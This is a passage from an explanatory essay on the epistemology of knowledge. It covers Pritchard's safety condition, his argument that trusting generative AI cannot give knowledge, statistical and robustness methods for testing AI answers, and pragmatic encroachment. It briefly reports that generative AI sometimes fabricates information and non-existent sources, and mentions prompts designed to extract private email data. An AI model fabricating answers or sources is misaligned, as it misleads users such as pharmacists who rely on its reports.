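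Pritchard denies that the drinker knows. He thinks people confuse her with someone who overhears a conversation by chance. The eavesdropper is lucky to be in a position to find something out, but once there he hears it clearly and could not easily get it wrong, whereas the drinker is lucky that her belief is true. Pritchard says much the same about Kelp's case, because a clock that would show 8:22 whenever the man came down is, for him, no better than a stopped one. He grants that reading it correctly is an achievement, but not that it gives the man knowledge.

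Bogardus thinks that these cases fail for a different reason. Someone who finds a gas mask just before poison gas fills the room was in danger, but is safe once the mask is on. Likewise, the guest was in danger of a false belief while he was thinking about the disguise, but not when he spoke to Judy. The chapter *Safety* in *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge* gives a similar defence, and adds that it would be less tempting to say the guest knows where the party is if he had tossed a coin to choose his disguise instead of deciding.

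Bogardus then offers a case in which the danger has not passed. Smith has the world's most accurate clock in her office, but a radioactive substance nearby will decay at some unpredictable moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, while the clock is still running, and reads the correct time. Bogardus thinks she knows the time, although she could very easily have been wrong.

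He points out that several theories of knowledge agree, including some based on ability and one based on causal connections. But those theories don't make safety a requirement, so their agreement gives a defender of safety little reason to concede. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal has defended safety against the example, and Bogardus and Marxen's *Yes, Safety is in Danger* (2013) raises four objections to his defense. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* concludes that knowledge doesn't require safety and proposes a condition on how the facts and the evidence are connected.

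An assistant could be in Smith's position. Suppose an intruder's program will scramble a drug database at a random moment, and the assistant reads a correct entry about a drug interaction a second before that happens. Someone who thinks Smith knows the time should say that the assistant can know about the interaction. In Pritchard's view, the assistant would merely have been lucky to look in time.

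### Whether a safe true belief is always knowledge

Pritchard himself denies that safety and truth are enough for knowledge. In his example, a man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer whose readings vary at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his beliefs don't respond to it.

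For this reason, as Carter explains in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard now requires both safety and a true belief that comes from the believer's cognitive ability. *A Defense of Anti-Luck Epistemology* replies that a condition against luck can characterise knowledge by itself.

Machines can easily end up in Temp's position, because people act on their outputs. For example, a hospital system might guess at random which bed each patient is in, while the porters treat its answers as instructions and move the patients to match. Its answers would always turn out right, and it would get full marks on an accuracy test, but it would have no information about where a patient is until the porters had acted on its answer.

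### Pritchard's argument that generative AI is unsafe

In his 2026 article, Pritchard uses safety to argue that people can't gain knowledge simply by trusting generative AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who knows something formed the belief in a way that could not easily have led to error.
2. If someone believes a claim only because a source makes it, the first premise requires that the source could not easily have been wrong.
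3. Generative AI is usually right, but it could easily be wrong.
4. Therefore, nobody can know something just by trusting generative AI.

The conclusion is about users. Pritchard denies that generative AI has beliefs, so on his view it has no knowledge of its own. But if an AI system does have beliefs, the third premise would count against its knowing things too.

Pritchard uses the example of a parachute to show that something can be reliable but unsafe. The parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw means that it nearly fails every time someone pulls the cord, so nobody should trust it. Parachutists carry a reserve because it makes a fatal failure remote without making the main parachute more reliable.

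Pritchard cites two kinds of evidence that generative AI resembles this parachute. Generative AI sometimes fabricates information, including sources that don't exist, and it can describe one image correctly but get another badly wrong when people can't see any difference between them. He takes both to show what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". On this view, a model gives true answers by default because it imitates experts, but it has no concern for truth, so it could easily give false ones.

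Anyone who thinks that Smith knows the time will reject the first premise. The third premise is even more doubtful, because a 99% success rate can come about in two ways. Every parachute might have the flaw, or one in a hundred might be packed wrongly, in which case the other 99 are safe. Fabricated answers could be like the badly packed parachutes. The invented test results suggest this, since a third of the assistant's errors are on the 5% of questions about rarely prescribed drugs. Its answers about common drugs might then be safe even though it fabricates answers about rarely prescribed ones.

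This helps the system more than it helps the user. Someone who takes a parachute from the pile without being able to tell which are badly packed could easily have taken a bad one. A pharmacist who trusts every answer equally, without knowing which subjects the assistant is weak on, is in much the same position.

The altered images are weaker evidence. The study Pritchard cites dates from 2019, and people usually find such errors by deliberately searching for a change that fools the model. A mistake that requires a skilled attacker could not easily happen when no attacker is around.

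Error rates also do not establish whether a system's beliefs are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60% on the short factual questions of *SimpleQA Verified*, so on questions like those it could easily have been wrong. But when physicists checked reported errors on physics benchmarks, most came from the questions, the answer keys or the grading, not from the model. No single error rate covers generative AI as a whole. On Pritchard's account, even a very low error rate would not prove safety, since the lottery ticket holder's belief is unsafe even though it is wrong only once in a million times.

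### Random draws and close cases

Pritchard could make a stronger case from the random draw of tokens, since a model gives some probability even to very bad ones. Unless the software excludes those tokens, a different draw could have changed the assistant's "yes" to "no" with the same model and question. This seems much like a few lottery balls falling differently. If every possible wrong draw counts as a close case, the assistant knows nothing, even if the chance of a wrong draw is one in a billion.

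The same reasoning would imply that nobody remembers anything, since chance events in the brain might also, very rarely, make a person misremember a fact. Few people would accept that. Defenders of safety therefore need a way to treat some random events as remote. Williamson suggests that an event can be remote because it goes against a strong trend. For instance, people know that sixty golfers won't all score a hole-in-one on the same hole, even though there is a tiny chance they will.

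On this suggestion, it matters how many things would have to go wrong for the answer to be false. If the assistant answers with a single word, one unlucky draw is enough. If it first reasons at length and checks its reasoning, later steps may correct an unlucky early draw, so a false answer might require a series of unlikely draws, as with the golfers. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee this, since a model can also build on an early mistake.

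### Whether the argument also rules out learning from people

Human experts make mistakes and sometimes lie, which raises the question of whether Pritchard's argument would also rule out learning from other people. He replies that human errors are of a different kind. A confused expert is at least trying to be accurate, and a liar says what he believes to be false, but a model that fabricates an answer does neither.

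This difference may be real, but safety concerns how easily an error could happen, whatever its cause. A good thermometer is safe, although it has no concern for truth. Pritchard also accepts that pupils can and should rely on what the creationist teacher tells them about evolution, although she doesn't believe it. A source that is indifferent to the truth of what it says can therefore still be safe. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, notes that in Jennifer Lackey's examples, people learn from testimony something that nobody knew before.

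The comparison is also uneven. Pritchard considers experts speaking about their own field, and newspapers that are careful about lottery results, but he treats generative AI as one source on every subject. Human testimony would be an unsafe source too if it included every stranger's opinion about drugs. A fair comparison would be between a clinical pharmacist and a particular system answering particular kinds of drug question.

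Pritchard could answer that people can tell experts from strangers by their qualifications and reputation, while a chatbot may sound equally confident about everything. That is a good reason for users to be careful, but it doesn't show that the system's answers about common drugs could easily have been false.

### Systems that search or check their answers

Pritchard allows that future kinds of AI might be trustworthy, though he doubts that AI agents will be, since they are usually extensions of generative AI. He also allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its output.

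The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the second allowance. Claude could have produced a faulty proof, but Lean would have rejected it. The only question is whether Lean's support counts as independent. If a person runs the checker, Pritchard can say that the person knows the theorem by checking the proof, not by trusting AI. If the checker is one of the system's own tools, and the system reports only what passes, then the system is a safe source even though the model inside it is not. In that case, his argument would apply to a model answering alone, but not to every system built around one.

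Searching gives weaker protection. An assistant that looks up a drug interaction no longer depends only on its weights, but it can still pick a bad page or misreport a good one. No program can check a claim about two drugs the way Lean checks a proof. The closest substitute is a second source that does not share the first one's mistakes, such as a trial in patients to compare with a database entry. If the assistant answers only when the two agree, both would have to be wrong in the same way for it to mislead the pharmacist.

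## Measuring how easily an AI system could have been wrong

Nobody can observe the close cases that safety depends on, but a tester can change something about a situation and run the system again. This works better with language models than with people, who remember having just answered a question. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, point out that testers can query a model in separate sessions, so one answer doesn't affect the next. The results depend heavily on what the testers change.

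### What to vary

Testers can most easily vary the random draw of tokens by running the same prompt again with the same settings.

Testers can also vary the wording of a question. The pharmacist could easily have named the drugs in the other order or misspelt one of them, but could not easily have asked in rhyming couplets, so an error in response to couplets is weak evidence that the system could easily have been wrong. Even trivial changes can affect the answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an experiment by Ding with multiple-choice questions. The most common answer was right 50% of the time, but only 29% once Ding shuffled the options, so some of the agreement between repeated answers had been on a position in the list rather than on the content of an option.

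Irrelevant context includes earlier messages in the conversation and stray pages from a search. Dies and colleagues found that models withdrew many correct judgements after reading 100 statements about invented things, but pharmacists' conversations rarely begin with such statements. A more realistic test would put the question after several others about drugs that don't interact.

The training run is much harder to vary. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the text, so a second run on the same text would produce a somewhat different model. Few testers can afford to train a large model again, but they can compare models that already exist. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. The two models come from different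 companies and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much would change in a second run of the same training.

A different training run is also a doubtful example of a relevant close case. A pharmacist who nearly went to a college that taught outdated pharmacology can still know what they learned at a better one. But if the assistant's training text were evenly split between true and false claims about the two drugs, and the order of the text determined which claim it learned, its belief would resemble one chosen by a coin toss.

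Testers can replace the pages that the assistant's search returns with pages that deny the drug interaction, to see whether its answer depends on that evidence. But they can't change whether the drugs interact. Querying the assistant also can't show how easily the drugs could have failed to interact, which is a question for pharmacology.

### Why stability is not safety

An answer that never changes is unsafe if the facts could easily have been different. Suppose the assistant says that there is no known interaction between two other drugs. This is true, but only because a journal delayed the first report of an interaction by a week. The assistant answers from weights that its developers fixed months ago, so it would have said the same thing if the report had come out on time, and it would have been wrong. Testers could get this answer 200 times out of 200 without finding out that it could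 easily have been false.

A stable answer can still be false, and a false answer isn't knowledge, however safe the method looks. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all match the model's wrong default answer. On science questions, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain, and we can't detect them by repeating the question.

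Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The models were also wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of their answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore seems to make correct answers less dependent on chance, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to notice by asking again.

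### A certificate for recommendations

Vardi and Sedoc have turned several of these variations into a standard test, which they call a reliance certificate. It applies to choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. After the model makes a recommendation, the testers look for changes that reverse it:

| Tier | What the testers change | Example | Grade if the first reversal comes here |
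|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the random draw | The same question again | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording | Which is worse? | No Warrant |
| 2 | The situation, to a narrower one | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The situation, to a broader or related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

If nothing reverses the recommendation, it gets the top grade, Strong Warrant. Philosophers use "warrant" for whatever a true belief needs to be knowledge, but here it means how widely a recommendation is supported.

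To check that the tiers work, Vardi and Sedoc showed 18 people a sample of 24 changed questions. A majority classified 23 of them as intended, for example as narrower than the original. They then tested six models on 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed, ten for each grade. Average grades never fell where the experts expected them to rise, and a statistical test supported the expected trend in every model except GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model that got No Warrant on 36 of the 40 questions. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the expected grade on only 60% of the questions.

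On 100 further questions, people agreed more with one another where a model's recommendation had a higher grade, and this link was statistically significant for six of seven models. A model's stated confidence predicted its grade less well than one might expect. Two models gave 100% confidence to their recommendations on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but reversed those recommendations when the testers repeated the question.

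The certificate tests recommendations, not beliefs or truth. The 100 questions had no readily checkable answers, and people can agree on a wrong answer. Vardi and Sedoc accept that a "stubborn" model, which never changes its recommendations, could get Strong Warrant for all of them. They also note that a limited number of trials can only make support look wider than it is. They tested each question with ten repeats and about four rewordings. A system that errs 2% of the time would make no errors in 14 independent trials about 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75).

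For a factual answer, only Tiers 0 and 1 bear directly on safety, because the other tiers change the proposition. If two drugs interact only in patients with kidney disease, an assistant should give different answers for patients with and without the disease. This doesn't show that its original answer could easily have been false.

### How far repeated answers differ in meaning

Testers can easily count reversals when the answer is yes or no. Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how far answers differ in meaning:

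1. Put the same question to the model several times. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model.
3. Find the share p(C) of the answers that falls in each group C, and compute

H = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more groups. For example, a model might sometimes say that the cancer drug sotorasib targets the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and at other times G12D, which is wrong, and it can look certain each time. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model chose option D with no measurable uncertainty about the token, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which give a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

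Semantic entropy measures how much answers vary, regardless of whether they are true. The drug assistant's 196 right and 4 wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between two answers. The entropy would also be 0.14 bits if 4 answers were right and 196 were wrong, and it would be zero if all 200 gave the same wrong answer.

It still helps to find errors, because wrong answers tend to vary more. Given one right and one wrong answer, Farquhar and colleagues found that the question with the wrong answer had the higher entropy 79% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. They designed the method for arbitrary errors and say that it doesn't help with systematic ones. Later results confirm this:

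- Tan and colleagues got 82% to 92% on ordinary errors but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones.
- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 58% on questions about common misconceptions.
- In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the figure fell from 78% for models before post-training to 51% after it. When the researchers repeated questions that the post-trained models had got confidently wrong, 68% of the errors came back identically in ten draws.

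These experiments used fairly small models. Semantic entropy also measures only how answers vary across random draws, although Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending it to reworded questions and counterfactual scenarios.

### Proofs that an output cannot change

Instead of sampling variations, computer scientists can sometimes prove that none of them would change a classifier's output. For a classifier f and an image x, they try to prove that

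f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two images, treated as lists of pixel values, and r is the largest distance the proof has to cover. A common method works through the network layer by layer and calculates how far each unit's value could move. If the resulting limits are too loose to complete the proof, the program divides the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on each.

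Such proofs don't yet work for networks anywhere near the size of a chatbot. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks that the competing programs had to analyse. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used networks with fewer than 80,000 weights. The largest network of any type had 138 million, whereas Llama 3 70B has 70 billion.

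Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this limit by building a new classifier out of the old one. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each pixel, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy. The most common output becomes the new classifier's answer.
3. From the counts, work out a lower limit p on the probability of that output.
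4. If p is above one half, the new classifier's answer can't change within the distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range. The proof works because moving the image slightly also moves its noisy copies slightly, and only a limited share of them can cross into another class. Since p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee could be wrong, with a probability that Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%.

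On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 49% of the new classifier's answers were both correct and guaranteed within a distance of 0.5, falling to 12% at a distance of 3. Certifying 50,000 images this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher percentages at nearly ten times the speed, achieved partly by treating the network as linear near each image.

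A guarantee of this kind resembles strict safety because it rules out any change in the answer within a region. But it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, so researchers count only answers that are both constant and correct. The guaranteed distance may also fail to cover the relevant changes. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the guaranteed distances did not fully cover the changes that the researchers expected attackers to make.

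In text, a small change can turn one question into a different one. The names of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, differ by three letters. If an assistant's answer could never change when only three letters of the question did, it could not tell these drugs apart.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a language model answers acceptably. Its program draws prompts independently from a distribution that the tester specifies, counts the acceptable answers and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. For example, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that a small Qwen model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it. That figure is little evidence of how often the model would do so on ordinary prompts.

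### What 200 trials can show

The drug assistant made 4 errors in 200 trials, a rate of 2%. Another 200 trials might have produced one error or seven, so the true rate is uncertain. If the trials were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%.

A strict version of safety allows no error in any close case, so the interval is irrelevant to it. If the variations in the test were close cases, the four errors mean that the assistant does not know that the drugs interact. One error would have been enough to show this, but no number of correct answers could prove that the assistant's belief was strictly safe.

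A version that tolerates some error needs an upper limit on the error rate. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automatic graders, uses an exact method. After x errors in n trials, the limit u is the error rate at which so few errors would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, adding up from k = 0 to k = x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For 4 errors in 200, u is about 4.5%, so the assistant narrowly passes if safety allows an error rate of up to 5%. With a fifth error, u would have been about 5.2% and the assistant would have failed. The 5% limit is only an illustration, since Pritchard doesn't specify what share of close cases counts as "nearly all".

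If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. To support an error rate below 1%, the testers need

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials in a row without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, they need nearly 3,000. Short tests can therefore look more reassuring than they are. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a filter for unanswerable questions let through at most one of them in each test, but the upper limits on its failure rate were still 7% to 16%. A good system can also fail a demanding test by chance. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 trials without an error only about 22% of the time.

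All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the testers used 20 wordings ten times each, and all four errors came from the one wording that misspelt a drug's name. The assistant was wrong on 4 of the 10 trials with the misspelling and on none of the other 190. For estimating what share of wordings cause errors, the testers have a sample of 20, not 200. Finding one such wording in 20 is compatible with a true share of up to about 22%.

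Vardi and Sedoc insist that testers judge whether a variation is "reasonable" without considering whether it changes the recommendation, although they don't define the term, just as Sosa and Williamson don't define "close" cases. The testers should therefore have decided whether to include misspellings before they saw the errors. They shouldn't drop the misspelt question just because the remaining 190 trials, which had no errors, would support an error rate below 1.6%.

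More trials would give a better estimate of how often the misspelling causes an error, but would not show whether the misspelling is a close case, because that depends on how the pharmacist entered the names. A pharmacist who copied both names from an electronic prescription could not easily have misspelt them, so the four errors don't make the assistant's answer unsafe. If the pharmacist typed the names in a hurry, the mistake could easily have happened, and on the strict version the same answer from the same assistant is not knowledge.

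## How the cost of error could raise the standard for knowing

None of the conditions on knowledge discussed so far depends on what happens if a belief is false. A wrong answer about two drugs might cause a patient mild nausea or kill them, and the evidence for the answer could be equally good in both cases. Purism is the view that this difference doesn't affect whether anyone knows the answer, because knowledge depends only on truth-related factors such as evidence and reliability. The opposing view, pragmatic encroachment, is that knowledge also depends on the stakes, meaning what someone would lose by acting on the belief if it were false.

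### Two versions of a trip to the bank

Keith DeRose published the best-known example in 1992, and Jason Stanley later used a version of it. A couple are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to stop at the bank to deposit their wages. The queue is long, so the husband suggests coming back on Saturday morning. The bank was open when he went there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Little depends on when they deposit the money, and he says he knows the bank will be open.

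In the high-stakes version, the couple have written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday. The wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. The husband is as confident as before, but he now says he doesn't know the bank will be open and had better go in and make sure. In both versions, he has the same evidence and the bank will be open.

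Many philosophers think he speaks truly both times. In *Precis Of Knowledge And Practical Interests* (2007), Stanley takes such reactions to show that a person in a risky situation must often be in a particularly good position to count as knowing something.

### The argument from action

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath gave an argument that doesn't rely on how people use the word "know". Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, sets it out using their example of two men at a station in Boston. Jeremy is going on holiday and doesn't much care which train he takes. He asks a stranger whether the next one makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro, and the stranger says yes, because he heard so when he bought his ticket. Matt, who urgently needs to get to Foxboro, overhears them. The stranger may have misheard.

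The argument then runs as follows:

1. If someone knows that something is so, they may act as if it is so.
2. Matt may not act as if the train stops at Foxboro. He should check.
3. So Matt does not know that the train stops at Foxboro.
4. Jeremy has the same evidence as Matt, and he does know.
5. So what someone knows can depend on their practical situation.

One such pair of cases is enough for the argument to succeed. Most of its opponents accept that Matt should check but reject the first premise.

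John Hawthorne and Stanley defended a related rule, which Pinillos describes in *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*. It says that people should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if they know it. This rule makes knowledge necessary for treating a proposition as a reason, whereas the argument about Matt needs knowledge to be sufficient. Some philosophers defend both claims.

### When it pays to act

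How likely a belief has to be before it is worth acting on depends on what there is to gain and lose. Suppose that acting on the belief gains b if it is true and costs c if it is false, and that not acting yields nothing. If p is the chance that the belief is true, the average result of acting is pb − (1 − p)c. This is above zero when

p > c / (b + c)

In the bank case, we can treat joining the queue as not acting. Driving home saves the couple a wait if the bank opens on Saturday. If it doesn't, they waste a trip in the low-stakes version, and a cheque bounces in the high-stakes one. If the husband has a 90% chance of being right, he should drive home when the cost of error is three times the gain, but not when it is 99 times the gain.

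The drug assistant's two rates compare with the threshold like this:

| Cost of error, compared with the gain | Chance of truth needed | Is 80% enough? | Is 97% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | above 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 times | above 0.90 | No | Yes |
| 99 times | above 0.99 | No | No |

Being right 80% of the time is enough until the loss from an error reaches four times the gain from a correct answer, and 97% is enough until it reaches about 32 times.

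The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss c to the gain b. When an operation will save a patient's life if the diagnosis is right and end it if it is wrong, b and c are both very large but roughly equal, and the threshold is about one half. So the slogan that knowledge gets harder as the stakes rise is too simple. Kim reports that Charity Anderson and Hawthorne tried several definitions of "stakes" and doubted that the slogan was true on any clear reading.

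### From acting to knowing

A purist can accept every number in the table, because the formula determines only whether the husband should drive home, not whether he knows that the bank will be open. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists must be before they accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. But as *Pragmatic Encroachment* points out, he applied this only to acceptance, which is at least sometimes a decision. Fantl, McGrath, Hawthorne and Stanley extended similar ideas to knowledge, and purists reject this extension.

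The step is attractive because anyone who thinks people can know things without being certain has to say how likely a belief must be, and a fixed figure such as 95% looks arbitrary. Fantl and McGrath say a belief is likely enough when the remaining chance of error doesn't rule out using it as a basis for belief and action. The formula can then give the required probability for each decision.

Stakes could also affect knowledge without changing the required figure. Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner have explored the idea that higher stakes add to the possible errors a knower has to rule out. When little is at stake, the husband may only have to rule out that the bank never opens on Saturdays, which he can do from his earlier visit. When a lot is at stake, he also has to rule out that the bank has changed its hours since then, which he can't do from that visit, however rarely banks change their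 hours.

These proposals differ on whether someone holding a losing lottery ticket, at odds of a million to one, knows that she has lost. Her belief is more likely to be true than any threshold in the table requires, so she should know if only the rate matters. If she has to rule out possible errors, she may not know, because nothing she has seen rules out that her numbers came up.

They also differ in what a person should do to gain knowledge. If the husband remembered the bank being open on twenty Saturdays instead of one, his belief would be more likely to be true, but a phone call to the bank would rule out a change of hours. Raising the required rate makes the reliability condition stricter, while enlarging the set of errors makes the safety condition stricter, because it then covers more distant cases. We could ignore a misspelt drug name in a question about mild nausea, but it might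 count against the assistant's answer if a life depended on that answer.

### Contextualism

DeRose's own view is contextualism, on which the standard for knowledge depends on who is using the word "know". The word "tall" works similarly. A teacher can truly call a boy tall while a basketball coach truly says that the same boy isn't.

Kim retells DeRose's example of three colleagues who have a bet on whether John is at work. They stop by the office, see his hat on his door, and hear someone mention checking a letter with him. Thelma goes to collect her winnings and says that she and Lena both know John was there. The police stop Louise and ask her to testify that John was at work. She says that neither she nor Lena knows, since they only saw a hat and heard a remark.

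Thelma's and Louise's statements about Lena both seem true, but Lena's evidence and stakes are the same whoever is talking about her. If her own stakes settled whether she knew, Thelma and Louise could not both be right. Contextualists can say that both are right because the police inquiry raises the standard for knowing that applies to Louise's statement.

Contextualism has trouble explaining why people take back what they said. Suppose Thelma wins her bet, and the police then ask her whether she really knew that John was there. If the standard has merely risen, her earlier claim was true when she made it, and she should be able to defend it, but she would probably withdraw it. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, uses an argument of this kind from John MacFarlane.

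### How purists explain the cases

Purists agree that the husband should join the queue and that Matt should check. On their view, the stakes change only what is wise to do.

One reply is that people often should check what they know. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon studies a patient's chart in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the one to remove. She still checks just before the operation, as she should. If Matt's need to check means that he doesn't know, then the surgeon doesn't know either, which is hard to believe.

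Timothy Williamson grants a link between knowledge and practical reasoning but explains the judgement about Matt differently. Matt may know that the train stops at Foxboro without knowing that he knows it. Jeremy lacks this further knowledge too, but people judge its absence more harshly when more is at stake.

Jennifer Nagel's explanation is psychological. People with a lot at stake are usually slower to settle a question and less confident, so they may lose the belief and, with it, the knowledge. This fits how people behave but can't be the whole explanation. If we stipulate that Matt is as confident as Jeremy and gets on the train, he still seems to be acting on something he had no right to rely on.

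In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath considers the reply that whatever people know is well enough supported to be a reason for acting, but that the stakes don't affect what they know. On one version, other considerations can defeat that reason, so the husband could know that the bank will be open and still be wrong to drive home on that basis.

Weatherson, who defends a form of encroachment, argues that purists have to accept some very odd statements. In one example, Chamari has read in a good history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. A supernatural visitor offers her a bet that will give an infant somewhere one second of joy if the book is right, but make all of humanity suffer for ever if it is wrong. Purists say that she knows the date and should refuse the bet. But if asked why she should refuse, she seems to have to say that the battle took place in 1415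 but might not have taken place then, which sounds close to a contradiction.

This is a real disadvantage, though a purist can reduce it by choosing better words for her. "It was in 1415, but I wouldn't stake the human race on it" sounds sensible and is enough to explain her refusal.

### Whether a bet can destroy knowledge

Encroachment also has an odd consequence. If Chamari knew the date before the visitor arrived, she stops knowing it when he offers the bet and presumably knows it again when he withdraws the offer, though she has learned nothing about medieval history in the meantime. Weatherson accepts this and argues that every view of such cases implies something hard to believe.

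Weatherson's main example involves only $50. Anisa, who has read the same book, is playing a game in which she picks one of two sentences and wins the money if she correctly says whether it is true. The red sentence says that two plus two equals four, and the blue one says that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She picks the blue sentence, says that it is true, and wins. This was irrational, because she took a small risk for no extra money. Weatherson explains that during the game she doesn't know the date, and so doesn't know that picking the blue sentence and calling it true will win.

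Such a small prize can matter because, compared with playing red, playing blue gains nothing if the book is right and loses $50 if it is wrong. With b = 0, the formula gives a threshold of c/c, or 1, so any chance of truth short of certainty is too low.

A purist can say that Anisa knows the date but should still pick the sentence that is more likely to be true. Weatherson replies that this doesn't cover every case. If the blue sentence were "Thirteen times seventeen equals two hundred and twenty-one", it would have a probability of 1, like the red one, but red would still be the only rational choice. This reply works against a purist who compares the probabilities of the sentences themselves, but it is weaker against one who considers how reliable Anisa's arithmetic is, because she is more likely to make a mistake multiplying 13 by 17 than adding two and two.

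Baron Reed and DeRose raise another objection that makes the instability look worse. They point out that one person can be in two practical situations at once. Suppose a woman's belief is 97% likely to be true, and she has to make two decisions that depend on it. If the threshold for knowing is 90% for one decision and 99% for the other, she seems both to know and not to know the same thing.

Kim also reports the objection that people could gain knowledge just because evidence became more expensive. Suppose a belief is 97% likely to be true, and acting on it gains 1 if it is true and loses 9 if it is false. Without checking, the average loss from errors is 0.27 (0.03 × 9), so a phone call that settles the matter is worth making if it costs 0.1 but not if it costs 0.3. If knowing means not needing to check, someone could come to know that a train stops at Foxboro because the railway started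 charging more for calls.

A defender of encroachment can avoid this by tying knowledge to the possible errors that matter rather than to the price of a phone call. But the defender then needs another way to decide which errors matter, because the formula no longer does this.

### What people say when asked

Philosophers had mostly assumed that other people would react to the bank cases as they did. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested this on 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Each person read one version of the story, in which Bob tells his wife that he knows the bank will be open. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood how important the deposit was, which left 3,530. Of these, 85% of those who read the low-stakes version said Bob's claim was true, as did 82% of those who read the high-stakes version.

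Because people sometimes use "know" loosely, as with stress and ulcers, the researchers also asked whether Bob knew or only thought he knew. This lowered the figures to 63% and 58%, but the gap was still small.

Pinillos had found a much larger difference by asking how much evidence someone needs. His participants read about Peter, a student checking a paper for typos, and said how many times he would have to proofread it before he knew there were none. The median answer was 2 when typos hardly mattered and 5 when a single error could lose him an important grade.

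In *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015), Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer object that this result isn't about knowledge, because the difference remained when the question asked how many times Peter had to proofread before he "believes", "guesses" or "hopes" that there are no errors. People may have been saying how many times he ought to proofread. In a follow-up described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Advances in Experimental Epistemology*, participants answered the questions about hoping and knowing together. They required about twice as many readings for knowing as for hoping, and the stakes still affected their answers about knowing. The reviewer suspects that seeing both words led participants to guess that the researchers wanted different answers.

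Later studies found the same split between the two kinds of question. For *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) wrote six stories, each with four levels of stakes. In one, a researcher's mistake with a vaccine would give a volunteer mild symptoms at the lowest level and kill 100 people at the highest. The stakes did not affect whether participants agreed that she knew she was making the vaccine correctly, but in several stories the stakes did affect how much checking participants thought knowledge required. Participants were also far more likely to answer that someone could never know when the question was worded as how many times she could check and still not know.

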